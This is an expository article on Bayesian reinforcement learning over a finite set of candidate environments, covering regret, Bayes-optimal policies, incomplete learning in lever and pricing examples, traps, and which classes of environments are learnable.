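# Model-based reinforcement learning over a finite set of candidate environments: what Bayesian learners can and cannot guarantee about long-run reward

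## What is a Bayesian learner over a finite set of environments, and how is it judged?

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that act repeatedly, receive a reward after each action, and must learn by acting which behaviour earns the most. A model-based agent keeps an explicit model of how its environment responds to actions and uses it to plan. A Bayesian model-based agent starts with a list of possible models, gives each one a probability, updates the probabilities as evidence comes in, and acts on them. In the simplest case, the list is finite and includes the true model. A rover that lands on one of four known soil types and must work out which one while driving is in roughly this position.

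The agent learns and collects reward within a single lifetime. The natural way to judge it is to measure how much less reward it collects than an agent in the same position that knew the true environment from the start.

### Actions, histories and environments

At each time step, the agent picks an action from a finite set and receives an observation and a reward. The history is the ordered record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that takes the history and gives the next action, or a probability for each action if the agent chooses partly at random. An environment is a rule that takes the history and the latest action and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) uses this setup, with every reward between 0 and 1.

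The tutorial *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* illustrates these terms with a bird that can step on one of three levers to get seeds. If each lever drops seeds with its own fixed probability, regardless of the history, the problem is called a bandit. In an environment where the history matters, a lever might always drop seeds if the bird last stepped on a different lever, but only half the time otherwise.

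A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every history. Suppose the bird chooses lever 1 first with probability 0.5, and lever 1 gives no seeds with probability 0.1. The history "lever 1, no seeds" then has probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Each further step multiplies this by two more probabilities, one from the policy and one from the environment.

Much of the theory concerns a narrower kind of environment, the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses the finite version, which has finitely many states and actions, a starting state, a table of transition probabilities and a reward for each state. The example of the lever that depends on the bird's last step becomes an MDP once the state records which lever that was. In principle, any environment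 becomes an MDP if the whole history counts as the state. This helps little, because no state then recurs, and what happens in one state doesn't by itself show what will happen in another.

The agent has a finite list of possible environments, called candidates or hypotheses. Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is on this list.

### Putting a value on a whole life

An endless stream of rewards has no finite total in general, so the theory weights later rewards less. With a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, the value of a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on is

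(1 − γ) × (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …).

The factor in front makes the weights add up to 1, so the value is a weighted average of the rewards and, like them, lies between 0 and 1. The value of a policy in an environment is the expected value of the reward stream that the two produce together. Some papers use losses instead of rewards. A loss of 0.3 corresponds to a reward of 0.7, and the size of the difference between two policies is the same either way.

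How far ahead such an agent effectively looks depends on γ. Leike and colleagues define the effective horizon as the number of steps after which less than a small share ε of the total discount weight remains. For an ε of one per cent, the horizon is 459 steps when γ is 0.99 and 4,603 when γ is 0.999, so adding a nine to γ makes it about ten times longer. We can also read γ as the probability that the agent survives each step. Its expected lifetime is then 1/(1 − γ) steps, and it discounts later rewards because it may not live to collect them, even though it values every reward equally.

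### Prior, posterior and mixture

Before any data each candidate has a prior probability above zero. After a history h, Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of a candidate ν:

posterior of ν = (prior of ν × ν(h)) / (the same product summed over all candidates).

In this formula, ν(h) is the probability that ν gives to the observations and rewards in h, with the agent's actions taken as given. The formula omits the policy's action probabilities because they are the same under every candidate and cancel. Only the observations and rewards that follow the agent's actions are therefore evidence about the environment, not the choice of actions itself.

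Suppose a lever gives a reward with probability 0.9 under candidate A and 0.5 under candidate B, and the prior treats A and B as equally likely. Each reward multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Three rewards in a row raise the odds from 1 to 5.83, so the probability of A is then about 0.85.

| Payouts in a row | Odds of A against B | Posterior of A | Chance that the next pull pays |
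|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 3.24 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 5.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

A failure on the fourth pull would undo most of this increase. A failure has probability 0.1 under A and 0.5 under B, so it would divide the odds of A by five and lower A's probability to about 0.54.

The last column of the table comes from the mixture environment, a single environment formed by averaging the candidates, weighted by their prior probabilities. It behaves as if one candidate were drawn from the prior before the first step and then ran for the agent's whole life. For an agent that did not see the draw, the probability of the next observation is the average of the candidates' predictions, weighted by the current posterior.

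The mixture's predictions can depend on past observations even when those of the individual environments don't. The lever pays out with probability 0.9 under A and 0.5 under B, regardless of earlier pulls, but in the mixture the probability of a payout rises from 0.70 to 0.84 after three payouts in a row. Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, notes more generally that a mixture of MDPs is not itself an MDP. A good policy for the mixture therefore generally has to consider what the agent has seen so far, not only the current state.

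### Two meanings of "best"

Suppose the agent also has a second lever, which gives a reward with probability 0.6 under both candidates. An agent that knew A was true would always pull the first lever and average 0.9 per pull. An agent that knew B was true would always pull the second and average 0.6. Each of these is the optimal policy for its environment, meaning the one with the highest value there. Hutter calls the optimal policy for the true environment infeasible because following it takes knowledge that no learner has at the start, so it serves only as a standard for judging learners.

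The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest value in the mixture environment. It chooses actions using only the prior and the history. In the example, it starts with the first lever because an expected 0.7 is better than a sure 0.6 and the pull also provides information. It switches to the second lever if the payouts are poor enough. The definition needs no separate rule for exploration, because a pull that earns less now already has a higher value in the mixture if it improves later choices enough to make up for the loss at the given γ.

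Hutter shows that a policy's value in the mixture is the prior-weighted average of its values in the candidates. A policy that always pulls the first lever has value 0.9 under A and 0.5 under B, so its value in the mixture is 0.7. The Bayes-optimal policy does at least as well. Its value is at most 0.75, the average of the optimal values 0.9 under A and 0.6 under B, because no policy can exceed the optimal value in either candidate. Learning can therefore add at most 0.05 to the value of always pulling the first lever.

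### Regret

The regret of a policy in an environment is the value of the optimal policy for that environment minus the value of the given policy. It is never negative, and with normalised rewards it never exceeds 1. Bayesian regret is the prior-weighted average of regret over the candidate environments.

| Policy | Regret under A | Regret under B | Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first lever | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
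| Always the second lever | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 |

By the same averaging rule, Bayesian regret equals the average of the optimal values (0.75 in the example) minus the policy's value in the mixture. That average does not depend on the policy, so the Bayes-optimal policy, which maximises value in the mixture, also minimises Bayesian regret. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an online exposition of the same theory, uses this second property as the definition of the Bayes-optimal policy.

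Bayesian regret is an average over the candidates, so it can be low even when the policy does very badly in one of them. If a candidate has prior probability 0.01 and the policy loses everything there, the Bayesian regret rises by only 0.01. But no term in the average is negative, so the regret in any one candidate is at most the Bayesian regret divided by that candidate's prior probability. For N equally likely candidates, this bound is N times the Bayesian regret. Kosoy uses this argument to turn an average-case bound into a worst-case one.

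There is some dispute over which matters more, average regret under the prior or regret in each candidate environment. Someone who takes the prior seriously can argue that the average is the only thing to optimise, because before the data arrive the agent has no other way to compare policies. Kosoy's overview of her research programme, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), argues for low regret in each candidate, because an agent lives in only one world and a good average does not by itself explain good performance there. She also proposes that an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. On this view, learning which candidate is true means approaching the optimal policy for it, which requires low regret in every candidate. This requirement seems right for a theory of learning, though possibly no policy can meet it.

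### Why let gamma approach 1?

At any fixed γ some regret is usually unavoidable, because learning which candidate is true takes steps and early steps carry weight. Suppose an agent pulls the first lever 100 times, then settles on whichever lever is best under the more probable candidate. If B is true, the agent loses 0.1 per pull during the trial, or 0.1 × (1 − γ¹⁰⁰) in normalised value. That is about 0.063 at γ = 0.99, where the first hundred steps carry most of the weight, and about 0.001 at γ = 0.9999. As γ approaches 1, the loss from a trial of fixed length shrinks to zero, leaving only losses that persist however patient the agent is.

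A trial of 100 pulls also leaves a small probability, below one in ten thousand here, that the agent settles on the wrong lever for the rest of its life. For the regret to tend to 0, the trial must get longer as γ rises, while its share of the agent's horizon shrinks to 0. The definition of learnability therefore uses a family of policies, one for each γ. A set of environments is learnable if the regret of some such family tends to 0 in every one of them.

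One could instead keep the discounting fixed and ask whether, as time passes, the agent's future value from the history it has reached approaches the best achievable from that history. Leike and colleagues study this property, called asymptotic optimality. It is worthwhile but forgiving, because an agent can permanently damage its prospects at step ten and still satisfy it by acting optimally from then on. Regret is counted from the first step, so it includes the reward lost through that early mistake.

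### One lifetime or many episodes

In most practical reinforcement learning, the agent gets more than one chance. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025), a study of simulated robots, distinguishes an episodic setup, in which experience comes as a sequence of independent trials, from a continuing one, in which it comes as one uninterrupted stream. A game of Go is an episode because the next game starts with an empty board, however badly the last one went. In the robot tasks, the simulator returns the robot to its starting position at set intervals and, in some tasks, when it falls over. The study removes the timed resets but keeps those that follow a fall, because learning to stand up again under the existing reward functions is much harder and perhaps impossible.

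The two setups are formally closer than they look. *Deep SPI* (2025) writes an episodic process as an MDP with a special reset state, which gives no reward and leads back to the start with probability 1. It also recalls a standard result: if an MDP is modified to return to the start with probability 1 − γ at every step, the long-run frequency with which a policy visits each state equals its discounted frequency in the original process. Discounting rewards over one life and averaging them over many lives of random length therefore give the same score to a policy that looks only at the current state.

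The equivalence does not hold for a learner, because its memory survives a reset. An episodic agent can do badly in its first thousand trials and use what it learned in the next million, but an agent with only one life bears the consequences of its early mistakes in the same life in which it hopes to use what they taught it.

Some theoretical work does without a physical reset and instead defines regret so that lasting damage counts only in the episode when it happens. It divides time into episodes and compares the agent's policy with a rival that copies the agent in all earlier episodes and acts optimally only in the current one. Suppose the agent wrecks its machine in the third episode. From the fourth onwards, the rival inherits the wreck, so the measured regret drops to zero. Kosoy objects that an algorithm can have low regret by this measure and still make fatal errors, and that learners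 with a phase of random exploration end up in every trap they encounter. This may be tolerable in a simulator, but not when the agent controls a spacecraft or assists in surgery and no simulation is faithful enough to train in.

A trap is a state that, once entered, permanently reduces the long-run value a learner can achieve. Even with only two candidate environments, if they disagree about which first action leads to a trap, no learner, including the Bayes-optimal one, can guarantee that it will avoid the trap in both.

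### Why a finite set?

Assuming a finite set of environments is unrealistic, but it helps isolate why a learner fails. Over an infinite list, the prior probabilities must shrink towards zero, so there is no smallest one to divide by in a bound. Over a continuum, each single environment usually has probability zero. The extreme case is AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, whose prior covers every computable environment and favours those with short descriptions. No computer can run it. With finitely many candidates, the agent stores one number per candidate and can update these numbers exactly if it can compute each candidate's predictions. The true candidate also has a definite positive prior. Any remaining failure must come from having to act before knowing which environment is the true one. Kosoy observes that even for a finite class, vanishing regret is unattainable without further assumptions.

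Finite does not mean small, either. Twenty unknown yes-or-no features of the world already yield more than a million candidates.

Control engineers studied this problem early, in the field of adaptive control, which concerns steering a system whose parameters are unknown. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) divides the stochastic branch of the field into Bayesian problems, which start from a probability distribution over the parameter, and non-Bayesian ones, which start only from a set of possible values. Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, took the set to be finite. Their controller has a control law chosen in advance for each parameter value, and at every step it applies the law for the value with the highest likelihood so far. It keeps no prior, but like a Bayesian learner, it chooses actions that determine the data it learns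 from. Agrawal, Teneketzis and Anantharam (1989), in *Asymptotically efficient adaptive allocation schemes for controlled Markov chains*, studied a finite parameter set with an explicit reward for each action and the state that follows it.

Hutter came from the theory of general intelligence and dropped the Markov assumption. He allowed any finite or countable class of environments, each of which may depend on the whole history. Kosoy started her learning-theoretic programme from his AIXI, hoping to repair its shortcomings and develop a mathematical theory of agents strong enough to prove that a given AI design is safe. Her *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* narrows the class back to finitely many finite MDPs. The agent has a single life, in which it may meet traps and can consult an outside advisor.

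## What does the posterior learn, and why can the agent stop exploring too soon?

When the list of candidates is finite and includes the true environment, the probability of the true candidate is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior, and the agent's predictions about its own future become accurate, however it chooses its actions. Neither result guarantees that the agent will identify the true candidate, and an agent that doesn't can keep choosing the wrong action forever.

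### The true candidate survives

The ratio of the true environment μ's prior to its posterior is 1 before any data and rises whenever μ loses probability. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals ξ(h)/μ(h) after a history h, where ξ(h) and μ(h) are the probabilities that the mixture environment and μ give to the observations and rewards in h.

Suppose the lever pays out with probability 0.9 under A and 0.5 under B, the prior is even, and A is true. A payout on the first pull raises A's posterior to 0.643, so the ratio of A's prior to its posterior becomes 0.5/0.643 = 0.778. A failure lowers the posterior to 0.167, and the ratio becomes 3. Since A is true, the expected ratio after one pull is 0.9 × 0.778 + 0.1 × 3 = 1, the same as before the pull.

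The same thing happens at every later step. The expected next ratio is the current ratio times the total probability that the mixture gives to outcomes possible under μ. This total is at most 1, and it is less than 1 only if some rival allows an outcome that μ rules out. The ratio's expected next value therefore never exceeds its current value, and since the ratio is also never negative, it is a non-negative supermartingale.

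Such a quantity rarely grows large. A gambler whose stake starts at 1 and follows the ratio could cash out the first time it reaches 1/d. If the chance of reaching 1/d were greater than d, the gambler would leave with more than d × 1/d = 1 on average, which is impossible because the stake's expected worth never rises. The chance that the posterior of the true candidate ever falls below a fraction d of its prior is therefore at most d, which is a case of Ville's inequality. In the example, A's probability ever drops below 0.05 in at most one lifetime in ten.

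The bound covers the agent's whole infinite lifetime at once, and it holds for every policy because the calculation takes the agent's action as given at each step. But it is weak. If the agent starts with a million equally likely candidates, the true one has an initial probability of one millionth, and the bound still holds if that probability never changes.

A non-negative supermartingale also converges with probability 1, so the true candidate's posterior converges to a positive number, which need not be 1. In *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) studied a seller who has two hypotheses about demand. They proved that the seller's beliefs converge under any pricing policy, but that under some policies the seller remains uncertain forever.

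### Rivals fade out or come to agree

Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, describe what happens to each rival candidate ν. They look at its likelihood ratio to the truth, ν(h)/μ(h). With probability 1, one of two things happens:

- the ratio tends to 0, and the posterior of ν vanishes with it;
- the predictions of ν and μ merge, which means that the total variation distance between them tends to 0.

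The total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that ν and μ give to any event in the rest of the agent's life, given the history so far and the agent's policy. The result generalises a classical 1962 theorem on the "merging of opinions".

A rival hypothesis tends to lose posterior weight while its predictions about what the agent observes differ from the true probabilities. If an observation has two possible outcomes and the rival's probability is off by δ, the expected logarithm of its likelihood ratio to the truth falls by at least 2δ². For the lever above, with A true, δ is 0.4 and the bound is 0.32. The actual fall is 0.37, so B's odds typically shrink by about 31 per cent per pull. Harrison and colleagues use the same inequality to show that if the two hypotheses' predictions for the chosen action always differ by at least some fixed amount, the expected posterior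 probability of the false one falls exponentially. A rival can therefore keep its posterior weight only if its predictions for the observations the agent actually makes get closer and closer to the true probabilities.

The result also applies to the mixture environment. The mixture gives every history at least the prior of μ times the probability that μ gives it, so its likelihood ratio to μ can't tend to 0, and its predictions merge with the truth. Sunehag and Hutter also show that, on the normalised scale, a policy's values in two environments differ by at most the total variation distance between the environments. The reward that the agent expects from its own policy therefore converges to what the policy actually earns on average. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, summarises this part of the theory as showing how an agent can learn the value of its own policy.

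This result doesn't cover actions the agent doesn't take, because the distance between two candidates depends on the policy. If one lever behaves the same way in both candidates and another behaves completely differently, the distance is zero for an agent that will only ever pull the first. Such an agent can predict its own future perfectly and have no idea whether another policy would earn more. To act optimally, it has to compare its policy with the alternatives.

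### The safe lever

An agent can predict accurately and still act badly. In a small example, a safe lever always gives a reward of 0.6, while a risky lever always gives 1 under candidate A and 0 under candidate B. A single pull of the risky lever reveals which candidate is true, but pulling the safe lever reveals nothing.

Let p be the agent's probability of A. If it never tries the risky lever, its value is 0.6. If it tries the lever now and then acts on the result, it earns 1 at every step under A. Under B it earns 0 once and 0.6 from then on, which has value 0.6γ. The value of trying is therefore

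p + (1 − p) × 0.6γ.

This exceeds 0.6 exactly when

p > 0.6(1 − γ) / (1 − 0.6γ).

Delaying the test doesn't change the comparison. Pulling the safe lever for a while and then testing the risky one has a value between 0.6 and the value of testing now. Pulling the safe lever also leaves p unchanged, so an agent that prefers not to test at the first step has the same preference at every later step.

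| γ | Threshold for p | Value of trying when p = 0.1 | What the Bayes-optimal agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.370 | Never tries |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.586 | Never tries |
| 0.99 | 0.015 | 0.635 | Tries at once |
| 0.999 | 0.0015 | 0.639 | Tries at once |

Suppose the prior on A is 0.1, γ is 0.9 and A is true. The agent pulls the safe lever forever, earns 0.6 per step and has a regret of 0.4. Its future value stays 0.4 below the best achievable, so it isn't asymptotically optimal either. Both general results still hold. A keeps its prior probability of 0.1, and A and B make identical predictions about everything the agent observes, so the agent correctly expects 0.6 per step.

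The risky lever stays available throughout, and pulling it once at any time would fix the problem from the next step onwards, so this failure does not involve a trap.

The agent's decision not to test also follows correctly from its beliefs. At γ = 0.9, testing has a regret of 0 under A and 0.06 under B, so its Bayesian regret is 0.9 × 0.06 = 0.054. Never testing has a regret of 0.4 under A and 0 under B, so its Bayesian regret is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. If ten such agents faced the problem, one in A and nine in B, they would earn 0.6 each by never testing and an average of 0.586 by testing. If there are good grounds for giving A a probability of 0.1, not testing is the better choice.

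There may be no good grounds for the agent's prior. A rough prior is usually acceptable because the data will correct it, but here the prior leads the agent to avoid the only action that could produce that data. An agent with a prior of 0.14 on A would test and learn the truth in one step, while one with a prior of 0.12 would never learn it. Leike proves a much stronger result of this kind, that an unlucky or adversarial choice of prior can make the idealised agent AIXI misbehave drastically.

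The agent also does not always need to learn the truth. If B is true, an agent that never tests stays uncertain forever, but its regret is 0. Economists call this permanent uncertainty incomplete learning, and it reduces reward only when an action the agent has given up is better than the one it has settled on.

### Giving up on a good lever

An agent can also start exploring and then stop too early. In the earlier example, the first lever pays out with probability 0.9 or 0.5, which the prior treats as equally likely, and the other lever pays out with probability 0.6. With a γ of 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent starts on the first lever.

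A failure on the first pull lowers A's probability to 0.17. The agent keeps pulling this lever because, whenever A's probability is above about 0.10, even the simple plan of pulling it until the next failure has a higher value than switching. A second failure in a row lowers the probability to 0.04. The likely loss under B then outweighs anything the agent could gain under A within its horizon, so it switches. The second lever pays out equally often under both candidates, so pulling it leaves A's probability at 0.04 and the agent never goes back.

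If A is true, the first two pulls both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, and later runs of bad luck can have the same effect. For A's probability to fall from 0.5 to 0.10, the likelihood of B must grow to nearly nine times that of A. By the supermartingale bound, the chance that this ever happens when A is true is below 12 per cent. The agent therefore abandons the better lever in between 1 and 12 per cent of lifetimes, and loses 0.3 per pull from then on. A larger γ makes it persist longer, but for any fixed γ below 1, some finite run of failures is enough to make it stop, and that run has a positive probability.

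Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974) brought this problem into economics. In his model, a seller chooses among finitely many prices without knowing how likely a customer is to buy at each, so prices are the levers. The seller discounts future profit, has no final date and follows the optimal policy. As Harrison and colleagues recount, Rothschild showed that such a seller is not, in general, certain to end up with complete information about demand. Later economists extended the finding to much more general sets of actions. In these models, gathering information means giving up some reward now, and a rational agent stops once that loss exceeds what the information can still add to future reward.

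### Estimates that confirm themselves

A simpler kind of learner in adaptive control has a similar problem. Borkar and Varaiya studied a controller that always applies the control law for the most likely parameter value so far. They proved that its estimate converges, but the limit may be wrong. The limiting and true values give the same transition probabilities under the control law for the limiting value, but they may give different ones under any other control law.

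If each control law is the best one for its parameter value, the method is called certainty equivalence, because the controller acts as if its current estimate were certainly true. Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*, recount a 1974 result by Mandl on when this works. Suppose that any two parameter values give different transition probabilities for every action in every state. Then every action is informative, the estimate converges to the truth, and the long-run average reward is the best possible. The safe-lever example violates this strong condition, because the safe lever behaves the same way in A and B. Mete and colleagues note that the condition also fails in the two-armed bandit and in any problem with a real conflict between exploring and earning.

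The errors that survive all lean the same way. Write J(θ, π) for the long-run average reward of control law π when the parameter is θ. Let θ* be the limiting estimate, π* the best law for it, and θ₀ the true parameter. Since θ* and θ₀ give the same transition probabilities under π*, we have

J(θ*, π*) = J(θ₀, π*).

The left side is the highest reward any law can earn under θ*. The right side is the reward π* actually earns, which can't exceed the highest reward any law can earn under θ₀. A controller that settles on a wrong estimate can therefore underestimate the best achievable reward but never overestimate it. Mete and colleagues credit this observation to Kumar and Becker, who in 1982 proposed correcting for it by favouring parameter values with higher achievable reward.

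A controller that starts by believing in A pulls the risky lever, and if B is true, the missing payout corrects its estimate at once. A controller that starts by believing in B pulls the safe lever and never sees anything that contradicts B, even if A is true. Excessive pessimism can therefore persist where excessive optimism would be corrected, because a pessimistic controller avoids the action that would test its belief. *Optimistic World Models* (2026), a recent paper on deep reinforcement learning, cites this bias as a reason why agents that learn a model by maximum likelihood need to explore.

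A certainty-equivalent controller, unlike a Bayes-optimal agent, assigns no value to information, so raising its discount factor γ wouldn't make it explore. A Bayes-optimal agent with a prior of 0.1 on A and a γ of 0.99 tests the risky lever, but a certainty-equivalent controller whose first estimate is B never does, however long it runs.

### A seller with two hypotheses

The pricing study by Harrison and colleagues shows how often learning can stop in an ordinary problem. A seller offers each customer a price between 0.5 and 1.5, and the customer buys or doesn't. One of two demand curves is true. In the main example both are straight lines, one steep and one flat, and they cross at a price of 1, where half the customers buy under either curve. A sale or refusal at that price therefore gives no evidence about which curve is true.

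The seller updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and always sets the price with the highest expected revenue from the next customer. The study calls this the myopic Bayesian policy and reports that companies commonly use variants of it. When the seller's probability for the flat curve is 2/3, the best price for the next customer is exactly 1. At that price the seller's belief doesn't change, so it keeps charging 1 forever.

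| | Steep curve true | Flat curve true |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a sale at price p | 1.4 − 0.9p | 0.8 − 0.3p |
| Best price | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| Expected revenue per customer at the best price | 0.544 | 0.533 |
| Expected revenue per customer at a price of 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Chance that learning stops, from an even prior | 1/2 | 1 |

A seller can get stuck at 2/3 without starting there, because the belief moves towards 2/3 from either side. Harrison and colleagues prove that the belief can never jump across 2/3 when the demand curves are straight lines. A seller who starts at 0.5 must therefore end up either at 0, having ruled out the flat curve, or stuck at 2/3.

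We can calculate the chances in the last row from the seller's average belief in the flat curve. Averaged over both hypotheses, the future belief equals the current one, so the final belief must average 0.5. It is either 0 or 2/3, so it must be 2/3 with probability 3/4, and in those cases the seller gets stuck. If the flat curve is true, the final belief can't be 0, because the posterior of the true candidate never tends to 0. The seller then always gets stuck, which accounts for half of all cases. The remaining quarter must come from cases where the steep curve is true, so the seller gets stuck in half of those.

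The loss grows in proportion to the number of customers. In simulations with an even prior, the seller had lost the equivalent of about 27 customers' ideal revenue after 500 customers. The same policy did well with a different pair of curves, which were S-shaped logit curves. As the seller's belief passed 0.54, the myopic price jumped from 0.87 to 3.12, skipping the uninformative price of 0.95. The seller then found the true curve exponentially fast, and its total loss stayed below the revenue from four customers. This learning was a lucky by-product of prices chosen for another purpose. The study reports that curves for which the seller can get stuck were typical in its numerical experiments.

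The remedy is a small amount of deliberate experimentation. One version of the policy keeps the price a fixed distance from the uninformative price. Another follows the myopic policy until the belief nears the point where learning would stop, and charges a test price whenever that happens. Harrison and colleagues prove that under either version, the total expected loss stays below a constant no matter how many customers arrive. With well-chosen settings, the second version lost about four customers' worth of revenue over 2,000 sales attempts. They conclude that computing the exact optimal policy would be pointless in practice.

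The myopic seller ignores the future, so its failure doesn't show that Bayes-optimal agents fail too. A seller that looked ahead would see some benefit in a test price. But Harrison and colleagues also describe a 1984 paper by McLennan, who kept the two straight-line demand curves and the continuous range of prices and studied the optimal policy of a seller who discounts future profit. For some pairs of curves, this seller's prices still converge to the uninformative price with positive probability, a result that depends on the discounting.

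### When no prior is generous enough

In the safe-lever example, a higher prior on A would have made the agent test. At γ = 0.9, any prior above 0.13 is enough. In general, though, an agent can be Bayes-optimal under a prior that includes the true environment and still not be asymptotically optimal. AIXI's prior gives some weight to every computable environment, but according to Sunehag and Hutter, Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI isn't guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in every computable deterministic environment.

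Orseau's class is infinite. To see what this changes, we can extend the lever example by keeping the safe lever and candidate B but replacing A with an infinite list of candidates A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on. Under Aₙ, the risky lever gives no reward before step n and always gives a reward of 1 from step n onwards. B and each Aₙ can have any positive prior.

Suppose the agent tests the risky lever at step t and gets nothing. This rules out every Aₙ with n up to t and leaves only the later ones. Their combined prior probability shrinks towards 0 as t grows, because the prior probabilities of all the Aₙ add up to less than 1. After finitely many failed tests, the probability that the lever will ever give a reward therefore drops below the threshold of 0.13, and the agent stops testing for good. If the true environment is an Aₙ whose rewards begin after the last test, the agent never finds out and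 loses 0.4 per step from step n onwards. A prior that gives the Aₙ more weight delays the last test, but every prior leaves some Aₙ undiscovered.

Part of the difficulty comes from the class of environments. Sunehag and Hutter cite a later proof that, for a fixed γ, no deterministic rule for choosing actions from histories is asymptotically optimal in all computable deterministic environments. In the list of levers, an agent that stops testing misses the late payouts. If it keeps testing for ever and B is true, it gives up 0.06 of its future value at γ = 0.9 with each test, so its value never settles at the best achievable.

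Sunehag and Hutter point out that Bayesian agents can fail even in a finite class where every environment has positive prior weight, as the safe-lever example shows. Yet they also construct an agent, using a different rule for choosing actions, that eventually acts optimally in every finite class of deterministic environments. For finite classes, the failure comes from how a Bayes-optimal agent with a fixed γ weighs the reward it might lose by testing against the reward it might gain. In the safe-lever example, the threshold tends to 0 as γ tends to 1, so any positive prior on A is enough for the agent to test once γ is close enough to 1.

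## When is the Bayes-optimal policy's long-run reward guaranteed?

The safe-lever agent tests the risky lever once γ is close enough to 1, and Bayes-optimal policies behave similarly in a large range of problems. Suppose every candidate has a positive prior. If some family of policies has regret that tends to 0 in every candidate as γ approaches 1, then the Bayes-optimal policies do too. Hutter proved a version of this theorem and calls policies self-optimizing if their average reward approaches the best possible in every candidate. To apply the theorem, we need to know which sets of candidates have such a family of policies.

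### What learnable means

A class of environments is learnable if some family of policies π_γ, one for each γ, has regret tending to 0 in every member as γ approaches 1. Learnability is a property of the class, not of the individual environments. A class with only one member is always learnable, even if that environment has many traps, because its optimal policy has zero regret. A class can be unlearnable only when the same policy has to do well in several environments that require different actions.

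The definition also applies to each environment separately, so the regret may fall quickly in one and slowly in another. In a finite class, the regret is small in every environment once it is small in the slowest one, but an infinite class may have no slowest environment.

Researchers who count undiscounted reward over T steps use a parallel definition. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls a learner "no-regret" only if its total regret grows more slowly than T, so that its regret per step tends to 0, whichever environment in the set is true and wherever the learner starts. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) treats the set as the learner's assumptions about the hidden environment, and counts a learner as properly learning only if it converges to optimal play whichever environment in the set is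 true.

### Classes that can be learned

As a rule of thumb, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* suggests that a class of environments is learnable if no mistake made within a short period reduces the reward too much in any of them.

Bandits are the easiest case. Pulling a lever has no effect on later pulls, so a bad pull loses at most one step's reward. A simple learner plays the lever with the best average so far and keeps trying the others forever, but less and less often. By the law of large numbers, the averages approach the levers' true rates, so the lever with the best average is eventually the best lever. The trials take up a shrinking share of the steps, so the regret tends to 0. This learner doesn't use the list of candidates, so it works for any list, and every class of bandits is therefore learnable.

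In an MDP, a bad action can also leave the agent in a bad state, so it matters whether the agent can get back. An MDP is communicating if, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. In a finite communicating MDP, there is a number D such that an agent that knows the environment can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average. An agent in the worst state can travel to the best one and act optimally from there, so the optimal values of any two states differ by at most D(1 − γ). If D is 50, this bound is 0.05 when γ is 0.999 and 0.005 when γ is 0.9999. The value lost while recovering from a mistake goes to zero as γ approaches 1, so a learner can act at random until it has good estimates of all the transition probabilities, then follow the best policy for those estimates.

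Hutter calls an MDP ergodic if at least one policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1, which for a finite MDP is equivalent to being communicating. *REGAL* (Tewari, 2012) uses "ergodic" for a much stronger property, in which every policy keeps returning to the same set of states. It also defines a weaker property, weakly communicating, in which the states fall into two groups. The agent can reach any state in the first group from any other in that group, and it eventually leaves the second group for good under any policy. For example, a rover's landing site might belong to the second group if the rover is bound to roll off it and can't climb back.

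*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) describes weakly communicating MDPs as the most general set of MDPs for which a known algorithm can guarantee the best long-run average reward from a single stream of experience. Such an algorithm must work on every MDP in the set, but a short list of candidates can be learnable even if each contains a trap, as long as the trap is in the same place in all of them. If every map the rover considers possible shows the same cliff, the rover can avoid it and learn the rest.

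Learning is still possible when the agent can't see the state. In a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), the state changes as in an MDP, but the agent sees only an observation that depends on it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* reports that any class of finite communicating POMDPs is learnable. Roughly, the agent can't tell when it has returned to a good state, but it can see its rewards. If a plan earns less than it should, the agent can act at random for a while and then try again, since the random actions have some chance of taking it to a state from which the plan works.

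Hutter names other classes, including repeated games, prediction problems and processes whose next state depends on the last k states, but defers the proofs.

### From finite lists to countable ones

A countable class, meaning one whose members we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on, is learnable if all its finite subsets are. For each n, take a family of policies that learns the first n environments. At a given γ, look for the largest n for which the n-th family has a regret of at most 1/n in each of the first n environments, and use that family's policy. (If there is no largest n, any n above 1/(1 − γ) that meets the condition will do.)

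The chosen n grows without limit as γ approaches 1. For any N, the N-th family learns the first N environments. Since there are finitely many of them, the family's regret is at most 1/N in all of them once γ is close enough to 1, and from then on the chosen n is at least N. Once n reaches j, the regret in environment j is at most 1/n, so it tends to 0 as γ approaches 1.

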